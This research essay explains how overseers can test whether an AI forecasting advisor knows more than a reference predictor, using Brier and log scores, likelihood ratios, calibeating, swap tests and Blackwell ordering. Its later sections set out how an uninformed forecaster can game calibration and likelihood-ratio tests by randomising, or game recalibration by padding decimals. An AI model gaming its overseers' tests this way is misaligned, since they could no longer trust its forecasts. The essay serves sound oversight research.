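# Testing whether an AI advisor knows more than a reference predictor

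## The overseer's problem and the terms needed to state it

A reference test evaluates an AI system's probability forecasts by comparing them with another predictor's forecasts. The *overseer*, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on the system, may be unable to tell whether its forecasts are right. The overseer can still ask whether they are better than those of the other predictor, which could be a panel of engineers, a statistical model or a plain historical average. The AI system under test is the *advisor*, and the predictor it has to beat is the *reference predictor*, or *reference*. The comparison matters in practice because AI forecasts are now good enough that an overseer might be tempted to rely on them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, reported a system whose results were indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

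The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 storage dams and dikes in the western United States. Under these guidelines, the case for repairs or further study strengthens once a dam's estimated chance of failure passes 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 100,000 where a failure could kill 100 people. Suppose an AI advisor reads the drawings, inspection reports and seepage records of one old earthfill dam and estimates its chance of failure at 1 in 500 a year. The overseer has no measurement to check that estimate against, and the dam will almost certainly stand through the coming year whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

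Human engineers are in much the same position. Teams at the Bureau of Reclamation break a dam failure into a chain of events. For example, the reservoir reaches a critical level, water begins to scour soil from the foundation, nobody manages to stop it, and the crest collapses. The team estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it, then multiplies the probabilities. Experts usually estimate how the dam itself will respond by starting from 0.5 or a historical frequency and adjusting up or down. The bureau accepts that the results are inexact, but argues that an error of a factor of two or three should rarely change a decision.

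Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, counted 2,694 failures in 5,628,516 dam-years (one dam-year is one dam standing for one year), a rate of 0.00048, or about 1 in 2,100. They treat this rate as a rough order of magnitude, partly because old records are incomplete and partly because they count every recorded failure equally, whatever its consequences. It is still a natural reference. The advisor in the example puts this dam's risk of failure at about four times the historical average, and the overseer wants to know whether to believe that the advisor has information that the average leaves out.

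The dispute over Lake Purdy Dam in Alabama is a real example. *A Dam Outside Birmingham Could Collapse, Experts Have Said* (McMurrey, Terrell and Hedgepeth, 2026) reported in December 2026 that engineers think the dam could fail even in sunny weather, while the water utility that owns it calls it safe. Another year without a collapse would be consistent with both views.

### Why comparing is easier than judging

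The overseer would have to know the *true law*, the probabilities that actually govern what happens, to judge whether 1 in 500 is right, but needs only the forecasts and the outcomes to compare two forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives a simple example in which a fair coin toss determines whether it rains each day. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. Both are wrong, but 60% is closer, so a sensible comparison should come to favour that forecaster as the days accumulate, without anyone having to discover that the coin is fair.

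They add that an overseer who dismisses a lone expert has only unsupported beliefs to fall back on, and those may be worse than the expert's. An overseer with a reference can use that instead if the advisor loses. But a win shows only that the advisor is better than the reference. An advisor can beat a poor reference and still be badly wrong, as the 60% forecaster is.

### Hidden probabilities and missing outcomes

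People use the phrase "without ground truth" for two different predicaments, and a method that copes with one may be useless in the other.

Sometimes an overseer can observe outcomes but not their true probabilities. A real case has only one outcome, which does not reveal how likely it was; seeing rain, for example, does not show whether the chance of rain was 30%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds whose rules the researchers wrote, so the exact probabilities follow from the rules. The worlds cover peer review, secret leaks by an AI worker and corporate default. One invented company, for example, has a 0.123 chance of defaulting given everything its credit memo discloses. The researchers could therefore measure directly how far the probabilities stated by 16 models were from the correct ones.

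Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, doubted that a true probability of rain on a single day even makes sense. Defining it would require picking out all the days that were alike in every relevant respect, and forecasters would probably disagree about which days those were. An overseer doesn't need to settle this question, because even though a forecast can't be checked against a hidden probability, it can still be scored against what happened.

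The problem is harder when outcomes are missing. One cause is rarity, as with the dam. A dam produces an outcome every year, but everybody predicts a year without a failure, so such a year hardly separates one forecaster from another. If all 360 of the bureau's structures sat exactly at the 1-in-10,000 threshold, the bureau should expect one failure about every 28 years.

Outcomes may also come too late to help the overseer. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) deals with decisions that someone has to make while the outcome is still "unavailable, censored, private, or unresolved", and where only a proxy for the outcome, or nothing, may become available later. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers from 241 models in November 2026 to a survey question about that risk. The outcome will not be known in time to help an overseer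 decide which of the models to trust.

Acting on the advisor's warning can also prevent the overseer from observing an outcome. If the overseer believes the advisor and drains the reservoir, the dam stands, and nobody learns whether it would have failed with the water left in. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem with a government and an opposition. The public sees the results of the government's policies, but sees the results of the opposition's proposals only where the two coincide. Even if both sides recommend what they think best rather than what would help their reputations, the public cannot tell from the record whether the country would have done better by following the opposition.

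Many questions people now ask AI systems combine the two predicaments. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of language models estimate quantities such as the chance that an attacker of a given ability succeeds against a given target. This chance is a rate under stated assumptions. The outcome of a single attack is consistent with a wide range of rates, and attacks that match the assumptions may never be observed. Lorenz and Fritz therefore had to draw part of their evidence from stand-in questions with known answers, such as the success rates of AI agents on published security tests.

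### Scoring an advisor against a reference

When an outcome becomes known, the overseer can score the forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the advisor gives the event a probability of 0.8, the reference gives it 0.5, and the event happens, the advisor scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the reference scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

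The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, advisor at 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, reference at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score, advisor at 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Logarithmic score, reference at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

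Both are *proper scoring rules*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real probabilities. If the advisor believes an event has probability 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives it an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens the expected score to 0.17.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more sharply than the Brier score does, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) points out. The Brier score can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. If the dam fails, an advisor that gave failure a probability of 0.002 and a reference that gave it 0.00048 get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.996 and 0.999, but their logarithmic scores are 6.2 and 7.6. An overseer who cares about the difference between small and very small probabilities will see little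 of it in the Brier score.

A score by itself is hard to interpret, since some questions are easier than others. The *skill score* compares the advisor with the reference. It is one minus the ratio of the advisor's average score to the reference's. Zero means no improvement over the reference, one means perfection, and a negative value means the overseer would have done better with the reference. Wilson's teaching material for forecasters, *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, likewise uses the Brier score to measure accuracy and the Brier skill score to measure skill.

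Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the paper that gave the Brier score its name, contains the numbers needed for such a calculation. It scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19. Forecasting a climatological probability of 0.2 on every occasion would have scored 0.44, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.44, or about 0.57. Against a constant forecast of 0.5, the same ten forecasts would have a higher skill score, 0.62, only because that reference is worse. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's figures, but this doesn't change the skill scores.

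*Calibration* needs no reference. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events to which it gives a 30% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. This is a reasonable requirement but a weak one. Dawid noted that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is also calibrated. Similarly, an advisor that answered 0.00048 for every dam in the country would have matched the historical record without helping the overseer decide which dam to repair.

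### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability the advisor gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the reference gave to it. If the advisor's forecast is 0.8 and the reference's is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the event happens and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it does not. Over a series of questions, the ratios multiply. If eight of ten such events happen, the product is 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9, so the advisor gave the whole record nearly seven times the probability the reference did.

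This is the logarithmic score in another form. Write q₁, q₂, … for the probabilities that the advisor gave to the actual outcomes and r₁, r₂, … for those of the reference. On any one question the reference's logarithmic score minus the advisor's is

−ln r − (−ln q) = ln q − ln r = ln(q/r).

Sums of logarithms are logarithms of products, so over n questions the differences add up to

ln(q₁/r₁) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ) = ln(q₁/r₁ × … × qₙ/rₙ),

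which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole record. In the ten-question example the differences are 0.47 for each of the eight events that happened and −0.92 for each of the two that did not. They add up to 1.93, the logarithm of 6.9. An overseer who totals the advisor's lead in logarithmic score and one who multiplies likelihood ratios are therefore running the same test.

The identity also helps to explain why an overseer can compare forecasters without knowing the true probabilities. A forecaster's expected logarithmic score has an unavoidable part, which even someone who knew the true probabilities would have, and an extra part due to the forecaster's own error. Dai and colleagues stress that on real data nobody knows the size of the unavoidable part, so nobody can tell from one forecaster's score how close it came to the truth. But the unavoidable part is the same for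 all forecasters who face the same questions, so subtracting one score from another removes it. With the fair coin, the 60% forecaster expects a score of 0.714 per day and the 10% forecaster 1.204. Both scores include the same unavoidable 0.693, so the gap of 0.490 is entirely due to the difference in their errors. An overseer can estimate that gap from the record without knowing anything about the coin.

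### False rejection

Luck can still make an advisor that knows the true law lose to a reference that does not. Such an advisor is *informed*, and a test that fails it makes a *false rejection*. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, treats this as a type I error, the statistical term for rejecting a true claim. An *uninformed* advisor knows nothing about the true law and aims only to pass.

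Suppose the true probability is 0.8 on every question, the advisor gives 0.8, the reference gives 0.5, and the overseer passes the advisor if the final likelihood ratio is above 1. The advisor fails 20% of the time with one question and just under 9% of the time with twenty independent questions. A correct advisor is much more likely to fail the test in the dam example. Suppose the advisor correctly puts the chance of a dam failure at 1 in 500 a year, while the reference stays at 0.00048. Each year without a dam failure lowers the likelihood ratio by about 0.15%, while a dam failure would roughly quadruple it. The dam has a 98% chance of standing throughout a ten-year period, and if it does, the advisor fails the test despite being right.

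### Where the idea comes from

Weather forecasters worked on these problems first. Meteorologists had been arguing over how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Brier proposed his score at the US Weather Bureau. He worried that a bad grading scheme tempts forecasters into "playing the system" instead of stating what they expect. Dawid then made calibration a formal criterion and proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must expect to meet it. Economists and game theorists took up the subject in 1998, when Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass a calibration test by randomising its forecasts. The later literature on expert testing mostly examines one expert at a time. Kavaler and Smorodinsky found only a handful of earlier papers that compare experts with each other, including a 2008 paper by Nabil Al-Najjar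 and Jonathan Weinstein that also used the likelihood ratio.

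## What it means to know more than a reference predictor

An advisor can beat its reference without knowing anything more about any individual case. Suppose a reference sorts events into two groups of equal size. It forecasts 90% for every event in the first group, of which 70% happen, and 10% for every event in the second, of which 30% happen. Its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 in both groups, the same as a constant forecast of 50% would get. An advisor that copies the reference but replaces 90% with 70% and 10% with 30% lowers the score to 0.21. It will beat the reference over any long series of such events, but it still can't tell which events within either group are more likely.

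"Knowing more" can mean at least four things. In the table, q is the advisor's forecast, r is the reference's, and y is the outcome (1 or 0). p(q) is the long-run frequency of the event when the advisor forecasts q, p(r) is the frequency when the reference forecasts r, and p(q, r) is the frequency when the advisor forecasts q and the reference forecasts r.

| Reading | What it requires | Condition |
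|---|---|---|
| Better raw score | The advisor's forecasts, taken as they stand, have the lower average score | average of (y − q)² is below average of (y − r)² |
| Better recalibrated score | The advisor still scores lower after the overseer replaces every forecast with the matching frequency | average of (y − p(q))² is below average of (y − p(r))² |
| Extra information | The advisor's forecast helps to predict outcomes even for someone who already has the reference's | p(q, r) sometimes differs from p(r) |
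| Inclusion | The advisor has extra information, and the reference's forecast adds nothing for someone who has the advisor's | p(q, r) always equals p(q) |

Inclusion is the strongest of the last three. It implies a better recalibrated score, which implies extra information, the weakest of the three. A better raw score doesn't imply any of them, and none of them implies it, because a raw score depends on both the forecaster's knowledge and the numbers it attaches to that knowledge.

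An overseer can estimate all four from forecasts and outcomes alone, but cannot check any of them directly where the outcomes are missing.

### Better does not mean right

A forecaster can get a better raw score without being any better at telling rainy days from dry ones, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky's fair-coin example shows. The chance of rain is 50% every day. One forecaster always says 60% and has an expected Brier score of 0.26, while another always says 10% and has an expected score of 0.41. If the overseer recalibrates them, both say 50% every day and tie at 0.25.

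The better forecaster can still give worse advice on a particular decision. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50%, and someone sells tickets that pay a dollar if it rains. At a price of 55 cents, a buyer who trusts the 60% forecast will buy a ticket and lose 5 cents on average, while a buyer who trusts the 10% forecast will refuse. At 30 cents, the second buyer will still refuse and miss an average profit of 20 cents. The 60% forecast leads to bad decisions at prices between 50 and 60 cents, and the 10% forecast at prices between 10 and 50 cents. The Brier score in effect averages over all possible prices, so it favours the 60% forecaster, but an overseer who faces one particular decision may be in the range where that forecaster gives the worse advice.

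### Calibration, resolution and calibeating

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate two skills that a raw score mixes together. A forecaster sorts cases into groups, each containing the cases that get the same forecast, and it also puts a number on each group. The Brier score is the sum of two parts that correspond to these skills:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

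The calibration score is the average squared gap between a group's number and the frequency of the event in that group. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, which is low when the cases in each group turn out alike. The reference in the opening example has a calibration score of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and a refinement score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its copy has the same refinement score and a calibration score of zero.

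Forecasters often speak of *resolution* instead of refinement. Resolution is the average squared distance between the groups' frequencies and the overall frequency. In the example, half of all events happen, so the overall variance is 0.25. The groups' frequencies of 70% and 30% are each 0.2 away from 50%, so the resolution is 0.04. The refinement score is the overall variance minus the resolution, which is 0.21 here, so a higher resolution means a lower refinement score.

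Foster and Hart illustrate the difference with weather that alternates between rain and no rain. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry ones is calibrated, and so is one who gives 50% every day, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. An advisor could instead give 40% on every wet day and 60% on every dry one. Its raw score would be 0.36, worse than the constant 50% forecast, but an overseer who noticed the pattern could use it to forecast the weather perfectly, so its recalibrated score would be 0, better than the constant forecast's 0.25.

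A forecaster's numbers are easy to correct in hindsight, once all the frequencies are known. Foster and Hart showed how to correct them as the forecasts arrive. Their procedure replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the reference gave that same forecast. If the reference gives a 70% chance of rain today, and it rained on 40% of the earlier days with that forecast, the procedure gives 40%.

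They proved that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the reference's calibration score, whatever the weather does and however the reference behaves. They call this *calibeating*, or beating a forecaster by its calibration score. For yes-or-no events the shortfall after t questions is at most

(number of different forecasts the reference uses) × (ln t + 1)/t.

With two different forecasts and 1,000 questions, the shortfall is at most 0.016. The reference in the opening example loses 0.04 through poor calibration, so the procedure would beat it by at least 0.024.

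An uninformed advisor can run this procedure if it sees the reference's forecasts before giving its own and remembers past outcomes. Beating a badly calibrated reference on raw score is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. The overseer can remove this advantage by applying the same correction to both forecasters before comparing them.

The correction gives a perfect hindsight refinement score to any advisor that never gives the same number twice, because each case then forms its own group and the variance within each group is zero. An advisor could achieve this by adding meaningless decimals to its forecasts. The overseer can prevent it by rounding the forecasts to a small number of values, or by using only earlier cases to correct later ones, as Foster and Hart's procedure does.

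### Information the reference lacks

An overseer with both forecasts can group cases by the pair of forecasts. One group might contain every case where the reference gives 90% and the advisor gives 70%. Foster and Hart show that splitting groups this way never raises the refinement score. If the advisor's score is 0.15 and the reference's is 0.16, the score for the pairs is at most 0.15, so using both forecasts gives a lower error than using the reference's alone. A better recalibrated score therefore implies that the advisor has information the reference lacks.

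An advisor can know something the reference doesn't even if its forecasts are less accurate. Suppose half of the dams in a region have a hidden defect. The reference relies on a survey that is right about nine dams in ten, and it gives probabilities of 90% or 10%. The advisor relies on different evidence, which is right about eight dams in ten, and gives 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated, and their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16. If their mistakes are independent, a dam that both flag has a 97% chance of a defect, while a dam that only the reference flags has a 69% chance. Using both forecasts lowers the Brier score from the reference's 0.09 to 0.075.

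*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for this kind of extra information. It compares human experts with an algorithm, but the test needs only the expert's predictions, the outcomes and the data available to the algorithm, so an overseer could also apply it to an AI advisor. The null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction and the outcome are statistically independent among cases with the same data. Rejecting it means the expert has information that no algorithm could extract from those data.

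They explain with a simple model how an expert who knows something the algorithm doesn't can still be less accurate than the algorithm. The outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded quantity and some noise. The algorithm sees only the recorded quantity but uses it precisely. The expert sees both quantities, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of their own. For some natural choices of the distributions, the algorithm is much more accurate, even after the expert's predictions are rescaled to correct for bias. But only the expert's predictions reflect the unrecorded quantity.

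The test rests on the idea that if two cases look identical to the algorithm, and the expert has nothing else to go on, it is a matter of chance which case got which prediction. It runs as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data match, or nearly match.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Measure the expert's total error on the resulting data set, and repeat the whole exercise many times.
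4. Count how often the swapped predictions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, reject the hypothesis.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The reference was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that doctors compute from nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

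| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple cut-off at a score of 1 was more accurate than the doctors and missed hardly any more of the serious cases. The swap test still showed that the doctors knew something the score did not capture. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, a swap would have changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who later had an adverse outcome and sent home the one who did not. In the other two, they had done the reverse. By chance, about 22 pairs would be expected each way, and the researchers put the probability of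 a split this uneven at less than 0.001. They suggest that doctors may learn things from talking to patients that the score leaves out, such as whether they take blood thinners.

The study's weak point is that admission can affect the outcome. A bleed that doctors treat in hospital counts as adverse, while a similar bleed that stops by itself at home does not. This could make the admission decisions look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited because a separate specialist decides on treatment and they counted patients who came back. They acknowledge that their method doesn't otherwise handle predictions that influence outcomes, and an overseer who acts on an advisor's warnings will face the same problem.

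The overseer also has to choose how to match cases. Alur and colleagues note that one can match them on a particular algorithm's prediction instead of on its inputs, which is simpler but makes the test easier for the advisor to pass. If the reference gives 0.00048 for every dam, an advisor that only looked up each dam's age could count as having extra information, even if the age was already in the records behind the reference. Passing a test against a reference's forecasts may therefore show only that the reference made poor use of its data.

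### Information that includes the reference's

Two forecasters can each have information the other lacks. Foster and Hart (2026) give an example in *Proper Calibeating* with ten days, five of them rainy. A steady forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on five days, one of which is rainy, and 80% on the other five, four of which are rainy. A selective forecaster gives 100% on two days that turn out rainy, 0% on two that turn out dry, and 50% on the remaining six, half of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated. The selective forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 versus 0.16, but the steady forecaster does slightly better under the spherical score, another proper scoring rule. So even after recalibration, which forecaster scores better can depend on the scoring rule.

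The two forecasters suit different people. Someone who only wants to guess whether it will rain makes two mistakes in ten days with the steady forecaster and three with the selective one. Someone for whom a soaking is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella should carry one every day with the steady forecaster, but can leave it at home on two days with the selective one. Using both forecasters would be better than using either alone, because together their forecasts determine the weather exactly on these ten days. For example, when the selective forecaster gives 50%, it rains if the steady one gives 80% and stays dry if the steady one gives 20%.

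The statistician David Blackwell's ordering, from the early 1950s, picks out the cases where such conflicts do not arise. One calibrated forecaster ranks above another if everyone, whatever decision they face, would do at least as well on average with the first as with the second. Equivalently, someone who saw only the first forecaster's predictions could imitate the second's by adding noise. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) sets out the formal condition. If g₁(q | y) is the probability that the first forecaster gives q when the outcome is y, and g₂(r | y) is the same for the second, there must be a rule h for turning q into r, possibly at random but without looking at y, such that

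g₂(r | y) = Σ h(r | q) g₁(q | y), summing over all q.

In the hidden-defect example, the reference ranks above the advisor because flipping the reference's verdict at random one time in eight produces a verdict that is right 80% of the time, like the advisor's.

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) also uses a numerical check for calibrated forecasters. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, it averages the amount by which a forecaster's forecasts fall below t, counting zero when they don't. To rank above another, a forecaster must have at least as large an average at every threshold. At t = 0.1 the selective forecaster averages 0.02 and the steady one 0, but at t = 0.5 they average 0.10 and 0.15, so neither ranks above the other.

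Blackwell's ordering compares forecasters that people use one at a time, so it is weaker than inclusion. The less accurate advisor in the hidden-defect example ranks below the reference but still adds to it, because it makes its mistakes on different dams. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) describes a situation in which inclusion holds, where the better-informed expert sees everything the other sees and more. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out that the best way to combine two such experts is to follow the better-informed one.

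Foster and Hart express inclusion through the payoff from decisions. They take the best average payoff that someone could get by using both forecasts and subtract the best they could get from the advisor's alone. If the difference is zero for every decision problem, the advisor *subsumes* the reference. For an advisor that is also calibrated, the full condition is

p(q, r) = p(q) = q.

The first equality means that the reference adds nothing, and the second means that the overseer can use the advisor's number without adjusting it. Econometricians have studied a related idea, called forecast encompassing, since the 1980s.

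One real AI forecaster is rarely at least as useful as another for every decision. Feng and colleagues compared four language models on ten kinds of question about rain and the price of Bitcoin. For each pair, they estimated the largest advantage in average payoff that one model could give over the other in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that the outcome changes the payoff of any given action by at most 1. On one rain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's largest advantage over Qwen-Plus was 0.215, and Qwen's over Gemini was 0.082. Qwen was more useful to people who should act once the chance of rain passed about 23%, and Gemini to people whose threshold was about 65%.

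If the overseer ignores disadvantages of up to 0.05, more than 80% of the 60 pairs become comparable. But this measure uses the forecasts as given, and both models were badly calibrated on the rain question, with average errors of about 0.36. The results therefore show which model was safer to follow blindly, but are weaker evidence of which one had more information.

### Replacing, combining and deferring

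If an overseer will use only one predictor, the advisor should *replace* the reference only if it scores better. The overseer should compare raw scores if people will use the forecasts uncorrected, and recalibrated scores if the overseer can correct the forecasts first. In either case, the scoring rule should reflect the decisions people will make with the forecasts. If many people with different needs will rely on the forecasts, the overseer should look for an advisor that ranks above the reference in Blackwell's ordering, or comes close.

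To combine an advisor with a reference predictor, the overseer only needs the advisor to have information the predictor lacks. The advisor can be less accurate than the predictor. For example, an AI forecast that is less accurate than a market price can still improve on the price when the two are combined. Alur and colleagues caution that extra information is necessary for a useful combination but does not guarantee one, because someone still has to work out how to weigh the two sources.

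*Deferring* means following the advisor and ignoring the reference whenever the two disagree. This requires inclusion, as well as calibration if the overseer takes the advisor's numbers at face value. To check, the overseer can look at all the cases where the advisor gave, say, 70%. The event should have happened in about 70% of them, both where the reference gave 90% and where it gave 10%. The overseer can also reverse the roles in the swap test, exchanging the reference's forecasts between cases where the advisor's match. A clear result refutes inclusion, but a null result may mean only that there were too few disagreements to learn from. The check is also uninformative if the reference gives every case the same probability, because any advisor includes the information in a constant. An overseer considering deferring therefore needs a reference that contains the best information available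 without the advisor.

The emergency-room figures fail this check in both directions. The swap test shows that the doctors' decisions contained information that the risk score lacked, and the accuracy figures show that the reverse was also true. About 42% of all patients, and slightly under half of those the doctors admitted, had an adverse outcome. The best guess from the doctors' decisions alone would therefore be "no adverse outcome" for everyone, which is right 58% of the time. The score's cut-off at 7 was right 79% of the time. A hospital would have good reason to combine the doctors' decisions with the score, and no basis for deferring to either.

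## Why an advisor tested alone can pass while knowing nothing

An overseer who has no reference can still compare the advisor's forecasts with the outcomes. But if the overseer only requires the average forecast to match the share of rainy days, an advisor who knows nothing about the weather can pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how. Each day, the advisor adds up the probabilities it has given so far and subtracts the number of rainy days. It forecasts 50% if the result is zero, 0% if it is positive, and 100% if it is negative. At the end of each day the result is either 0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather.

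A calibration check would usually show that these forecasts are absurd, since it will often rain on days with a 0% forecast. But an uninformed forecaster can also pass a calibration check.

### Calibrated forecasts without knowledge

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) describes a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who controls the weather. If the rainmaker sees each forecast first, he can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so no forecaster can be calibrated against him. The same is true if the forecaster follows a fixed rule that the rainmaker knows, because he can work out each forecast himself. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against him. The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and the whole record, but he has to settle the weather before the forecaster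 tosses a coin.

Pomatto gives a simple version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The forecaster passes if, in the long run, it rains on no more than half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps two totals:

- The *excess* is the number of rainy days among the 25% days, minus half the number of 25% days.
- The *deficit* is half the number of 75% days, minus the number of rainy days among them.

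If the deficit is zero or negative, the forecaster says 75%. Otherwise, if the excess is zero or negative, it says 25%. If both are positive, it says 25% with probability deficit/(excess + deficit) and 75% the rest of the time, so it tends to avoid the forecast with the worse record. Here are six days against a hostile rainmaker:

| Day | Excess before | Deficit before | Chance of saying 25% | Forecast | Weather |
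|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% | Dry |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | Rain |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 25% | Rain |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 75% | Rain |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | Dry |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 75% | Rain |

On days 1, 2 and 5 the rainmaker could predict the forecast and chose the weather that counted against it. On the other days he had to guess. The forecaster is still failing after six days because it rained on both of the 25% days, but the rainmaker can't keep the forecaster failing forever.

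The two totals stay small relative to the number of days because the sum of their squares grows slowly on average. Before day 4 the sum is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. If it rains, the sum rises to 2.5 with probability 1/3 and falls to 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 1.5. If the day is dry, it falls to 0.5 with probability 1/3 and rises to 2 with probability 2/3, also an average of 1.5. With the forecaster's odds, the average is therefore the same whichever the rainmaker chooses. If negative totals count as zero, the sum grows by at most 0.25 a day on average, so its expected value after T days is at most T/4. The totals are then typically no larger than √T/2, which is 5% of the number of days after 100 days and 0.5% after 10,000.

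Hart proves that N³ days are enough for some randomised method to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. This means 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most ten percentage points, and 8,000 days for five. According to Hart, journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

The overseer might ask for more than calibration. Foster and Hart argue that expertise shows in the refinement score, which a forecaster lowers by separating wet days from dry ones. But without a reference, the overseer doesn't know what score to require. If a fair coin decides the weather, an informed advisor says 50% every day and gets a refinement score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing. A pass mark below 0.25 would fail the informed advisor.

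### Why a cleverer test does not help

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that the problem extends far beyond calibration. His theorem covers every test that meets these conditions:

- The overseer reaches a verdict after a finite number of outcomes.
- An informed advisor passes with high probability, say 95%.
- This holds for every possible law, because the overseer rules none out in advance.
- The advisor may choose its forecasts at random.

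An uninformed advisor that knows the test can then pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 95%, for every possible sequence of outcomes.

The proof uses the same kind of game. The advisor reports a law for the whole sequence, the rainmaker chooses the sequence, and the advisor wins if it passes the test.

1. Suppose the rainmaker chooses the sequence at random, and the advisor knows the odds. Those odds are themselves a law. An advisor that reports them is informed, so it wins with probability 95%.
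2. The advisor therefore has a good reply to every way in which the rainmaker might randomise.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games of this kind. If one player has a good reply to each randomised strategy of the opponent, that player also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.
4. The advisor can use that single strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. It wins with probability 95% even if the rainmaker settles on one particular sequence.

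The third step is the surprising one. Hart compares it to concluding that because every child has a mother, one woman is the mother of all children. Such an inference is usually invalid, but von Neumann's theorem justifies it when the players can randomise and have finitely many options. There are infinitely many possible laws, so the general proof needs Ky Fan's later extension of the theorem, which accounts for the small loss below 95%.

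We can also argue by contradiction. If every randomised report failed too often on some sequence, the rainmaker would have a mixture of sequences that beat every report. But the advisor could report that mixture and would pass, because the overseer has promised to pass an advisor that reports the true law.

An uninformed advisor can pass even when it is tested against a fixed reference. Suppose the overseer passes any advisor whose final likelihood ratio against a published reference is above 1. Pomatto notes that an uninformed advisor can pass after n days with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, whatever happens. With two days and a reference that always gives 50%, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 1/4 under the reference. The advisor picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives the other three 1/3 each. Unless the sequence it picked occurs,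 its likelihood ratio is 4/3 and it passes. Over ten days there are 1,024 sequences, so the advisor fails with probability 1/1,024, although its ratio when it passes is barely above 1. An overseer who demanded a much larger ratio would fail an informed advisor whenever the reference was close to the true law, unless the overseer had excluded laws close to the reference from the start.

Collecting more outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an uninformed advisor can pass even when the overseer keeps testing forever and may reject the advisor at any time, using only the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to tests whose verdict depends on the entire infinite record. The theorem requires the test to be a Borel function, a technical condition that ordinary statistical tests meet. It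 also assumes that the advisor forecasts only a limited number of periods ahead.

### Forecasts for histories that never occur
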